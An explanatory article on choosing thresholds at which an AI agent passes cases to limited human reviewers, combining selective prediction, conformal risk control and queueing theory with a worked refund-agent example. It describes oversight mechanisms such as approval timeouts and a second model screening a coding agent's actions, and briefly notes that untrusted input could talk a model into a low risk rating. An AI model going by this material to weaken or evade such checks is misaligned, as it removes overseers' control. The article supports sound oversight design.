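# Setting AI escalation thresholds when human reviewers have limited time

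## What is an escalation threshold, and why does reviewer time limit it?

An escalation threshold is the cut-off at which an AI system stops settling cases alone and passes them to a person. Passing on a case or proposed action is called an escalation. Companies use these thresholds when cases arrive faster than people can review them, as with card payments, social media posts, customer refunds, and the commands a coding agent proposes to run. The system settles most cases, and a team of reviewers handles the rest.

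Designers plan escalations in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, which addresses product and engineering teams, recommends escalating after repeated failures, such as when an agent still cannot understand a customer after several tries, and for high-stakes actions, such as cancelling an order or authorising a large refund. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that reviewers start approving without reading when every action goes to a person, but that without any human review nothing limits what the agent may do. It advises pausing the agent only where human judgement would change the outcome.

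### From a risk score to a decision

The system picks out those cases using a risk score, which is its own estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its answer or action is to be wrong or harmful. It escalates a case if the score is at or above the threshold and acts if the score is below it. With a threshold of 0.3, a refund agent settles a request scored 0.12 and escalates one scored 0.41. Wang and Rachev (2026) use the same rule in *Operating Imperfect AI*, a mathematical study of AI systems backed by a fixed team of experts. They note that scoring a case takes under a tenth of a second while reviewing it takes minutes, so the system can score every case even though people can review only a small share.

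Scores come from several sources. Wang and Rachev assume a calibrated probability of error, so about one in five cases scored 0.2 is wrong. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use a cruder signal in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. They have a language model answer the same question several times and take the size of the largest group of matching answers as its confidence. They caution that matching answers can still be wrong.

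Other designs use plain rules. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business software system that raises an action's risk level by one step if it affects more than ten items and by another if nobody can undo it. If the level exceeds the limit for automatic execution, the action waits for approval. AWS prefers fixed rules because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the request could adopt a low risk rating from that text.

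*Transaction risk prevention*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, shows thresholds in everyday use. Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default treats 65 and above as elevated risk and 75 and above as high risk. It blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though merchants on some plans can send the elevated-risk payments to their own review queue. Reviewers there see the middle band, and software decides the cases above and below it. With one cut-off or two, the reviewer time needed depends on how many cases go to a person.

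Raising the threshold means fewer escalations, which gives the system more autonomy and people less work. Wang and Rachev also follow this convention, but not every paper does. Saketos and colleagues set their threshold on the model's accuracy and escalate whatever falls below it, so raising their threshold sends more cases to people. In *SARC*, a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on AI agents, Besanson (2026) uses "tightening" an escalation rule to mean escalating more.

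A manager can't predict reviewers' workload from the threshold alone. A threshold of 0.3 could produce ten escalations an hour or two hundred, depending on how many cases score 0.3 or more. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the system escalates, and coverage is the share it decides alone. If a refund agent escalates 60 of 600 requests, its escalation rate is 10% and its coverage is 90%. If 27 of the 540 decisions it made alone are wrong, its unreviewed error rate is 5%. The denominator is 540 because the measure covers only cases that no person saw. Researchers in selective prediction, who study models that may decline to answer, call this rate selective risk. Raising the threshold usually increases both coverage and the unreviewed error rate.

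### What happens while a case waits

Some escalations block an action until a person answers. In Pan and Hou's design, the software suspends the request, stores the details of the proposed action, and resumes only on approval. The agent can do other work in the meantime. AWS describes agents that acknowledge a request and leave the approval running in the background while the user checks back later. The customer whose refund is on hold still has to wait for the reviewer.

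In non-blocking escalations, the system goes ahead and a reviewer may correct the result afterwards. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, a payment in the review queue has typically already gone through. The reviewer can let it stand, refund it, or refund it and report fraud. Stripe also supports blocking escalations. A merchant can authorise a card without collecting the money, and Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* explains that approving the review does not collect it. Someone still has to press a separate button, or the merchant has to automate that step.

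The choice between a blocking and a non-blocking queue depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action and how long the customer would have waited anyway. Stripe observes that a shop shipping physical goods has time to review an order before it leaves the warehouse, but at a business that delivers immediately, review may create a bottleneck for good customers. Both queues take the same amount of reviewer time. When reviewers fall behind, customers wait longer if the queue is blocking, and mistakes go uncorrected for longer if it isn't.

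A blocking escalation also needs a timeout default, a rule for what happens if no reviewer answers in time. The default can be to refuse, wait or proceed.

Besanson argues for refusal when no reviewer responds in time. In a worked example about purchasing, an agent must hold any order of €50,000 or more for a human decision, and the system denies the order if no decision arrives within 600 seconds. AWS likewise describes the safe fallback as "typically blocking the operation". Refusal suits purchases better than refunds, where a customer with a valid claim would go unpaid because reviewers were busy.

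Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model screens a coding agent's risky actions. When that model refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. The system asks a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and if no person is available, it ends the process.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) examines the programs that surround a language model and carry out its actions. Four of the five tested on this point let an unanswered approval request wait without limit. Joshi's rule is that a running program should never answer an approval request automatically. AWS takes nearly the opposite view and lists approval workflows without a timeout among common mistakes, because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are away. They disagree less than it seems, because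 they are considering different reviewers. Joshi is writing about the person who started the task and is probably at the screen, and proposes refusing approval requests immediately when nobody is watching the task. AWS is writing about organisations with designated reviewers, who may be off shift.

Besanson warns against letting an action proceed by default when no reviewer responds, because this cancels the escalation rule exactly when the queue is overloaded. Non-blocking escalation has this default built in. For example, a payment that has already gone through stands if nobody reviews it.

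### Six reviewers and 600 requests an hour

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent receives 600 refund requests an hour. Six reviewers handle the escalations, and each case takes five minutes. One reviewer can finish 12 cases an hour, so the team can finish 72, which is its reviewer capacity.

Utilisation is the number of escalated cases arriving per hour divided by reviewer capacity. If the agent escalates 10% of requests, 60 cases an hour reach a team that can finish 72, and utilisation is 60/72, or about 0.83. The backlog is the number of escalated cases waiting or under review at a given moment. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, who model human review of AI output as a queue, state the condition for keeping it in check: utilisation must stay strictly below 1. At 1 or above, work arrives at least as fast as people can do it, and waiting times grow without bound. Writing *e*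 for the escalation rate, the condition for the refund team is

600 × *e* < 72, and therefore *e* < 0.12.

The team cannot sustain any threshold that escalates more than 12% of requests. Even 12% is too much when requests arrive irregularly, because reviewers cannot save unused time from slow periods for busy ones.

| Escalation rate | Escalated cases per hour | Utilisation | Backlog over an eight-hour day |
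|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 0.42 | rises and falls, no lasting growth |
| 10% | 60 | 0.83 | rises and falls, no lasting growth |
| 15% | 90 | 1.25 | grows by about 144 cases |
| 20% | 120 | 1.67 | grows by about 384 cases |

After a day of escalating 15%, the team would still have 144 extra cases to review, which would take two hours to clear if no new cases arrived. If the agent went back to escalating 10%, the team would reduce the backlog by only twelve cases an hour and would need twelve hours to clear it.

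The ceiling depends only on the number of requests, the number of reviewers and the time each case takes. A better model may produce fewer high scores, so that a threshold of 0.3 catches 8% of requests instead of 20%. That brings the company under the ceiling, but the ceiling stays at 12%. If cases take six minutes, capacity drops to 60 an hour and the ceiling to 10%. Reviewers can raise the ceiling by working faster, but they may be less careful.

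Headcount can also overstate capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity as the attention of the scarcest layer of reviewers, such as senior staff or specialists. If only two of the six reviewers may approve refunds above a certain sum, those refunds need a separate queue, which can handle 24 cases an hour, or 4% of all requests. In their model, errors that reviewers miss can also return to the same team as more work. Six complaints an hour at ten minutes each would occupy one of the six reviewers full time and lower the refund team's ceiling to 10%.

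A deployer's threshold has to suit both the model's accuracy and the size of the review team, which different people tend to consider separately. The people who build the system tend to choose the threshold by measuring errors on test cases and finding the score below which mistakes are rare enough. Someone else sets the size of the review team from a budget. Suppose the builders choose a threshold of 0.2, and 18% of requests score 0.2 or more. The agent then escalates 108 cases an hour. Nine reviewers would finish exactly 108, which puts utilisation at 1, so the company needs at least ten. If the budget is set first and pays for only six, the threshold has to be high enough that fewer than 12% of requests are escalated, whatever error rate that leaves among the unreviewed requests.

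Wang and Rachev prove a general version of this. They set a limit on the expected loss from the system's unreviewed errors, find the highest threshold that stays within it, and count the cases that must then go to people. If that number exceeds reviewers' capacity over the long run, either the queue grows without bound or the system exceeds the limit by settling cases it should have escalated. The result holds for every possible policy, including those that change the threshold from minute to minute. The proof relies on little more than counting cases in and out, so the result should apply to real teams well beyond the paper's simplified model. Besanson reaches the same conclusion for regulated uses of AI agents, where the escalation rule also determines how many operators the organisation must employ.

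Much of the research on when a model should hand over to an expert ignored limits on reviewer time. Wang and Rachev point out that it usually assumes a fixed cost for each question put to a person. That fits crowdsourcing, where more money buys more workers. With a fixed team, one more case mainly delays the cases behind it, and the delay depends on how long the queue already is. For this reason, Saketos and colleagues' system weighs the chance that the model is wrong against the congestion that another review would cause.

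*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends documenting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period, and regularly measuring how long cases have been queued and how quickly they are approved. The limit needs recalculating whenever demand changes. Suppose six reviewers can finish 72 cases an hour between them. If refund requests rise from 600 to 900 an hour, the six reviewers can sustain an escalation rate of less than 8%. The same threshold that escalated a comfortable 10% of requests the week before now sends them 90 cases an hour.

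## How does the threshold trade errors against escalations?

Six reviewers can keep up with the refund agent only if it escalates fewer than 12% of requests. At that rate, the number of wrong decisions that still go out depends on how well the agent's risk scores separate its mistakes from its correct decisions. Researchers in selective prediction have studied the tradeoff between errors and escalations since the 1950s, mostly with models that classify images or answer questions.

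### The risk-coverage curve

If the system settles *m* of *n* cases alone and gets *k* of those wrong, then

coverage = *m* / *n*

unreviewed error rate = *k* / *m*

Each threshold produces one risk value and one coverage value, and plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat this curve as the full performance profile of a model that may abstain.

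To compare how well two models abstain, coverage (the share of questions they answer) should be held equal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more correct ones, but neither fact shows which is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%.

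Suppose the refund company tests its agent on past requests with known correct outcomes and sorts the requests by risk score. The agent's error rate turns out to be lower than the 5% assumed earlier.

| Requests, riskiest first | Requests per hour | Chance that the agent is wrong | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4% | 24 | 40% | 9.6 |
| Next 4% | 24 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Next 2% | 12 | 12% | 1.4 |
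| Next 1.5% | 9 | 8% | 0.7 |
| Next 8.5% | 51 | 5% | 2.6 |
| Remaining 80% | 480 | 0.5% | 2.4 |

With no review, the agent makes 21.5 errors an hour. If it escalates the riskiest 10% of requests, it handles the other 540 alone and gets 5.7 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.05% on unreviewed requests. The same calculation gives the other points on the curve. The figures in the last column hold only if reviewers correct every mistake they see.

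| Escalation rate | Reviews per hour | Unreviewed errors per hour | Unreviewed error rate | Extra reviews per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 21.5 | 3.6% | – |
| 4% | 24 | 11.9 | 2.07% | 2.5 |
| 8% | 48 | 7.1 | 1.29% | 5 |
| 10% | 60 | 5.7 | 1.05% | 8.3 |
| 11.5% | 69 | 5.0 | 0.93% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 120 | 2.4 | 0.50% | 20 |

Returns diminish quickly because reviewers see the riskiest requests first. The first 24 reviews an hour catch nearly ten errors. Raising the escalation rate from 11.5% to 20% adds 51 reviews an hour and catches between two and three more errors, but the total would exceed the capacity of a team that can finish 72 cases an hour. The remaining 2.4 errors are among 480 requests that look safe, so a reviewer would have to read about 200 of them to find one.

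### Choosing a point on the curve

C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for choosing a threshold in 1957, in a paper on character recognition, and returned to it in 1970. Suppose an unreviewed error costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the system has a probability *p* of being wrong about a particular case. Settling the case alone then costs *p* × *L* on average, while escalating it costs *c*. Escalation is cheaper when

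*p* × *L* > *c*, and therefore when *p* > *c* / *L*.

The best threshold for the probability of an error is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The AI should escalate a case when the probability is above that threshold. Applying this rule to each case also gives the lowest total cost, because the costs of separate cases add up.

If five minutes of a reviewer's time costs €3 and a wrong refund decision costs €50, the threshold is 0.06. The agent then escalates the four riskiest bands, or 11.5% of requests. Reviews and errors together cost about €455 an hour, compared with €464 at an escalation rate of 10%, €480 at 20% and €1,076 with no review. The total changes little near its lowest point, so a company that estimates its costs roughly will lose little.

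Chow's rule does not account for the size of the review team or the length of the queue. If a wrong decision cost €90, the threshold would fall to 0.033 and the agent would escalate 20% of requests, whether or not anyone was free to review them.

Many companies cannot measure errors and reviews in the same units, because a wrongly refused refund loses goodwill while a review costs wages. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares two formulations that avoid this problem. A company can cap the unreviewed error rate and maximize coverage, or it can set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. If the refund company caps the error rate at 1%, its agent must escalate about 10.6% of requests. If the company instead requires coverage of at least 88.5%, the lowest error rate it can reach is 0.93%.

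*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits the capped error rate to Pietraszek's 2005 work. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener published an algorithm for the special case in which some strategy makes no errors. Chow's 1957 paper had already covered the limit on abstentions, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). This limit fits a review team of fixed size because, according to the 2019 paper, it suits situations in which the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the abstained cases.

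Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, provided the true probabilities of error are known. The system settles every case below some level of expected risk and escalates every case above it. It may have to choose at random which cases exactly at the cut-off to escalate. To escalate exactly 11% of requests, for example, the refund agent would escalate the riskiest 10% and a random two-thirds of the next band.

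A limit on escalations implies a cost per error, even if nobody has stated one. An agent that escalates 11.5% of requests has a threshold between 0.05 and 0.08. If each review costs €3, a threshold in that range is right for a company whose errors cost between €37.50 and €60 each. A company that believes its errors cost €200 each and still escalates 11.5% of requests has too few reviewers by its own estimate.

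### Ranking and calibration

The shape of the curve depends only on how the score ranks cases. Suppose a software change divides every risk score by three. The order of the requests stays the same, so some threshold still produces each row of the table. But the scores are no longer calibrated, meaning they no longer match how often the agent is wrong. A threshold of 0.06 now escalates only the top 8% of requests, and the unreviewed error rate is 1.29% instead of the 0.93% the company expected. The company can fix this by checking some cases with known outcomes and moving the threshold to 0.02.

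Moving the threshold can't fix a poor ranking. If the agent gave every request a score of 0.036, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 3.6% of its decisions are wrong, but useless for choosing what to review. Reviewers could only pick requests at random, and the error rate among unreviewed requests would stay at 3.6% however many they reviewed.

When scores are calibrated, the error rate on requests the agent settles alone is lower than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.06, the agent has less than a 6% chance of being wrong on each of these requests. Its average error rate across them is 0.93%, because most requests score far below the threshold.

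Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection, and their experiments support this. They trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require several steps of reasoning. They rewarded one version for correct answers and calibrated confidence, and another for giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The calibration-trained version had a much smaller mismatch between confidence and accuracy (0.05 against 0.24). Yet on the 10% of questions where each version was most confident, the calibration-trained version was right 53.5% of the time and the ranking-trained version 66.0%.

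A perfect score would rank every wrong decision above every correct one. The refund agent could then escalate 3.6% of requests and leave no errors, but with its actual scores, the error rate is still 2.07% after it escalates 4%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this shortfall the selective classification gap and prove that five sources of error together limit its size. Some outcomes can't be predicted from the available information, for example when an honest and a dishonest claim look identical on file. The model may be too simple to learn a real pattern. The score may put cases in the wrong order. The test sample may be too small to place the threshold accurately. Finally, training may have stopped short of the best model, or conditions may have changed since.

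Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on image classifiers suggest that ordinary calibration doesn't fix how a model ranks cases. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed the order of the cases. To check whether the ranking can still improve, they describe training a second model to predict where the first one errs. If the second model's predictions beat the first model's own confidence, there is room for improvement. Since one change to a model often affects several of the five sources of the gap, a deployer can't expect to divide the whole gap among them.

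### What conformal risk control guarantees

A threshold that leaves a 1% error rate on test cases may do worse on new ones simply because the test sample was lucky. Conformal risk control makes an allowance for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* cases whose correct answers are known and a measure of loss that shrinks as the system becomes more cautious. They then choose the least cautious setting for which

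(total loss on the *n* cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target and *B* is the largest loss that one case can cause. The added *B* stands for the next case and assumes the worst about it. The expected loss on that next case is then at most α, whatever model produced the scores.

The refund company could assign a loss of 1 to each request the agent settles alone and gets wrong. With 1,000 test requests and a target of 1%, the formula allows at most nine such errors, since (9 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 1%. If the test requests match the table, the agent has to escalate about 10.6% of them.

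The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the test cases and the new case could swap places without changing the statistics. A change in customers' behaviour breaks this assumption, so the company has to keep checking the threshold while it is in use. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the company might have drawn, so one unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that misses the target.

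A further condition is that the loss must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Unreviewed errors as a share of all requests meet this condition, because escalating another case can only remove an error or leave the count unchanged. The error rate among unreviewed requests, however, can rise. If an agent settles 500 requests with five errors and then escalates 20 of the correct decisions, that rate goes from 1% to 1.04%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that can rise in this way, their method can miss the target by almost any amount.

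Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, supplies a guarantee that does cover the unreviewed error rate. The rate can exceed the target α by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × *K* / (*n* + 1),

where *K* is the expected value of the largest number of places that the cut-off moves in the ranking when one test case is left out. A score that ranks well keeps the cut-off stable and *K* small. With 1,000 test cases, a 1% target and a *K* of 2, the allowance is about 0.4 percentage points, which is large next to the target. Ten thousand cases would bring it down to 0.04. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a compatible result by another route: the excess grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate thresholds and shrinks as the test sample grows.

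Some systems apply conformal methods a second time, to the cases that pass the threshold. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) points out that choosing the threshold from the test cases alone breaks exchangeability among the cases that remain. The paper's method restores exchangeability by including the new case in the calculation. A faster variant skips this step but offers a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

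### Confidence signals and trained abstention in language models

A language model does not come with a reliable risk score, so developers have to build one. Zhang and colleagues compared several scores on three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. When the score was the probability that the model assigned to its own words, 59% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The share rose to 85% with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Semantic entropy is slower because the model has to answer each question repeatedly. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, needs marked answers for training but adds little computation afterwards.

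Asking the model to check its own answer also helps, though less dependably. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking reduced a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on science questions. At a maximum error rate of 10%, coverage rose from under 1% to 46%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a simpler score based on the answer's total probability gave 37.5%. A deployer therefore has to compare signals on its own cases.

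Developers can instead train a model to say that it does not know. This fixes coverage during training, which is awkward for a company whose request volume changes from week to week. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one leading method, TruthRL, with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The 85% achieved with semantic entropy was close to TruthRL's 84%, so TruthRL's remaining advantage over an external threshold came from answering better.

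They then trained a model only for accuracy and used a probe with an adjustable threshold to decide when it should abstain. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from one reasoning model, where it was about five points. On the other two models, the new approach was 0.3 points worse. The stronger argument for a threshold outside the model is that it performs about as well as the best method that trains the model to abstain, and the deployer can still adjust it.

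Good ranking can't make up for a model that is often wrong. Luo and colleagues tested their models on medical exam questions, where accuracy without abstention was between 57% and 59%, and aimed for 75%. Their ranking-trained model reached 78.9%, but only by answering 3% of the questions and leaving the rest to people. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% and fell short at 72.2%. These two accuracy figures are based on about 38 and 18 answered questions, too few to establish which method is better, but they do show that a strict target can leave people with nearly all the questions. A more accurate model would answer more questions at the same target, and current leading models are far stronger than the ones in these tests.

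There is less evidence on agents. Zhang and colleagues leave them to future work, and Luo and colleagues exclude multi-turn conversations because their method needs answers that software can mark automatically. An agent also has more chances to make an error. If it takes 20 actions in a task, each with an independent 0.5% chance of an unreviewed error, about 10% of tasks will contain at least one.

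*READY or Not* (2026) applies the risk-coverage curve to agents inside companies and counts the outcome of human review as part of the system's reliability. This can change the result considerably. At an escalation rate of 10%, the refund reviewers receive about 16 wrong decisions an hour. If they miss a quarter of them, about four more errors get through each hour, in addition to the 5.7 that nobody reviewed.

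### How one threshold can serve groups unequally

The unreviewed error rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 54 of the 540 requests that the refund agent settles alone come from customers writing in a language it handles poorly, and three of the 5.7 hourly errors occur in those requests. The error rate for these customers is 5.6%, compared with about 0.5% for everyone else, but the company's overall rate is still 1.05%.

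Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues documented this problem in 2021, in work described by the Stanford AI Lab. They tested models on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, so the model learned to look for the drain. It missed the condition in patients who did not yet have a drain, for whom a diagnosis matters most. Abstaining on uncertain X-rays raised average accuracy but did little for these patients, because the model was confidently wrong about them. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the group the model classified least accurately fell as it abstained more.

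The researchers also found that, for a broad class of confidence distributions, abstaining more improves accuracy for a group if the model is right on at least half of that group's cases before it abstains on any, and reduces it otherwise. A refund agent is normally right far more often than that, so more escalation would probably help all of its customers, but not equally. The Stanford AI Lab account recommends training a model to be about equally accurate for each group before adding a threshold. This requires developers to know the relevant groups in advance and label the training data by group.

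A more recent proposal gives each group its own threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested it on three small models answering school science questions grouped by difficulty, with a 10% limit on errors. With a single threshold, errors exceeded the limit in about 10% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same, and in up to 47% when it shifted moderately. With separate thresholds and no shift, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials.

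This protection would give reviewers more work. One of those two models left 15% of questions unanswered with a single threshold and 52% with separate thresholds. Its error rate fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, so much of the additional abstention was more than the limit required. Salem and colleagues attribute most of the excess to the way their method calibrates each group's threshold, and some to a statistical correction for testing several groups at once. A team that can review less than 12% of cases could not handle that increase, and would have to reserve separate thresholds for the few groups where errors do the most harm.

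## How many escalations can a review team absorb?

The refund team's backlog would grow without end if its escalation rate reached the 12% ceiling. Cases have to wait even at much lower rates, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate these waits. It grew out of Agner Krarup Erlang's early twentieth-century work on calls to the Copenhagen telephone exchange.

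### Why cases wait when the team has time to spare

In queueing theory, λ stands for the arrival rate, here the escalated cases per hour, and μ for the service rate, the cases one reviewer can finish in an hour. For the refund team at an escalation rate of 10%, λ is 60 and μ is 12. With *s* reviewers, utilisation is

ρ = λ / (*s* × μ).

If a case arrived every minute and each review took exactly five minutes, a team of six would have five reviewers busy and one idle, and no case would wait. Real cases arrive unevenly, and some reviews take much longer than others, so a queue forms. The team can shorten it only with spare capacity, the difference between the rate at which it can finish cases and the rate at which they arrive.

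Suppose a busy spell leaves a backlog of 12 cases. At an escalation rate of 8%, the team has spare capacity of 24 cases an hour beyond what it receives, so it clears the backlog in half an hour. At 10%, it needs an hour. At 11.5%, its spare capacity is only three cases an hour, so it needs four hours, and another busy spell will probably come before then. As utilisation approaches 1, spare capacity approaches zero, and the time needed to clear even a small backlog grows without limit.

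Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog to the time that cases take:

average backlog = λ × average time from escalation to decision.

The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any mix of review times, as long as the averages cover a long period when the backlog is not steadily growing. A manager who can see the backlog but has no record of individual waits can use it to estimate the average wait. If 69 cases arrive an hour and the backlog averages 26, a case takes on average 26/69 of an hour, or about 23 minutes, from escalation to decision.

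### Erlang C and the refund team's waits

Erlang's C formula gives the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, writes it in terms of the offered load, *a* = λ/μ, which is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy on average. The formula compares two quantities:

*Q* = *a*ˢ / (*s*! × (1 − ρ))

*F* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ˢ⁻¹/(*s* − 1)!

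*Q* is proportional to the time during which all reviewers are busy, and *F* to the time during which at least one is free. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) The chance of having to wait is therefore

*C* = *Q* / (*Q* + *F*),

and the mean wait before a review begins is

*W* = *C* / (*s* × μ − λ).

The denominator is the team's spare capacity. At an escalation rate of 10%, *a* is 5, *Q* is 130.2 and *F* is 91.4, so 59% of cases wait. Dividing 0.59 by the spare capacity of 12 cases an hour gives an average wait of 0.049 hours, or 2.9 minutes.

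| Escalation rate | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait (minutes) | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 0.42 | 5% | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 8% | 48 | 0.67 | 28% | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 60 | 0.83 | 59% | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| 11.5% | 69 | 0.96 | 89% | 17.7 | 26 |
| 11.9% | 71.4 | 0.99 | 98% | 98 | 122 |

Escalating 11.5% of requests instead of 10% gives the team 15% more work and makes the average wait six times as long. Under Chow's rule, 11.5% came out about €9 an hour better, but that calculation left out the cost of waiting. If the company wants average waits below five minutes, it can escalate at most about 10.6% of requests. Alternatively, hiring a seventh reviewer would cut the average wait at 11.5% from 17.7 minutes to 2.1.

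Individual waits vary widely around these averages. At a 10% escalation rate, 40% of escalated cases go straight to a reviewer and about 8% wait more than ten minutes. At 11.5%, more than half wait more than ten minutes.

The figures come from a model that assumes Poisson arrivals, meaning that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Any free reviewer can take the next case, nobody withdraws a request, and the queue has unlimited room. Besanson applies this model to escalations from AI agents, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) applies it to cases on which an AI model abstains. Wang and Rachev also assume exponential review times and a single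 pool of equal experts.

The waits are also long-run averages. At 96% utilisation, a queue needs more than a day of continuous work to settle at its average. A team that starts each morning with an empty queue would therefore see waits shorter than 17.7 minutes, but a team that carries over the previous day's cases would not.

Large teams can safely run closer to capacity than small ones, because random fluctuations partly cancel out. A common staffing rule, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain at length, is

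*s* = *a* + β√*a*,

where β sets the level of service. The refund team at 10% has an offered load of 5 and one reviewer to spare, so its β is about 0.45. A company with ten times as many requests would have an offered load of 50. The same β would call for 54 reviewers, after rounding up, instead of 60. They would be busy 93% of the time, yet the average wait would be only about 0.6 minutes. D'Auria proved that the chance of waiting always falls as the load grows if β stays the same.

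### How variable review times lengthen the queue

Erlang C fixes the variability of review times by assumption. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows any distribution of review times, but it applies to a single reviewer:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *V*)/2 × mean review time.

Waits rise steeply near full capacity because of the congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. The factor is about 2 at a utilisation of 0.67, about 5 at 0.83, 24 at 0.96 and 99 at 0.99.

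In the variability factor, (1 + *V*)/2, *V* is the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. *V* is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution. Suppose a lone reviewer receives ten cases an hour. If each takes exactly five minutes, the average wait is 12.5 minutes. If 90% take three minutes and 10% take 23, the mean is still five minutes, but *V* is 1.44 and the average wait is 30.5 minutes. The long cases fill 46% of the reviewer's working time, so a new case often arrives during one of them.

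Longer reviews increase the wait both directly and by raising utilisation, the share of time the reviewer is busy. Suppose a lone reviewer receives an average of 10 cases an hour, arriving at random, and review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes. Cases then wait 25 minutes on average before review. If the mean review time rises to 5.5 minutes, the average wait rises to about an hour.

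### Faster work can mean longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to show that an AI tool can save people time on average and still lengthen their queue. They treat the team as a single reviewer with the team's combined capacity. In their example, a task takes an average of one hour by hand, and *V* is 0.10 because most tasks take about the same time. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft. In 15% of tasks, an error gets past the check and causes rework, which takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Mean human time per task falls to 51 minutes, but *V* rises to 1.25.

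When 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, the average wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. Waits remain longer with AI until arrivals reach about 0.76 an hour. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to capacity that the time AI saves matters more than the variability it adds. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is almost five hours without AI and just over three with it.

The example shows that a company cannot predict from average handling time alone whether its queue will shorten. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the figures for illustration, so the crossing point has no special meaning for other workplaces. They also count rework as part of the original task, although in practice it often returns later as a separate case.

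They treat rescuing an overloaded team as a separate question, because it depends only on the average human time per task. If 1.1 tasks arrived per hour, people working by hand would fall steadily behind. Sending more than 61% of tasks through the AI would bring the workload below the team's capacity, even though rework would keep review times variable.

### Escalated cases are rarely average ones

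A company that estimates review time per case using records from when staff handled every request will probably get too low a figure, because the agent now settles the easy cases. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) describes the same sorting in content moderation, where a model filters out clear-cut posts and people review the rest. Platforms usually set that filter by its accuracy, without considering its effect on the queue.

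Suppose 95% of refund requests would take a reviewer four minutes and the other 5% would take 24, for an average of five. If the long requests make up 20% of escalations, the average review takes eight minutes and *V* rises from 0.76 to 1.00. Six reviewers can then finish 45 cases an hour instead of 72, so the ceiling on the escalation rate drops from 12% to 7.5%. If the agent escalated only the long requests, *V* would fall to zero because every review would take 24 minutes.

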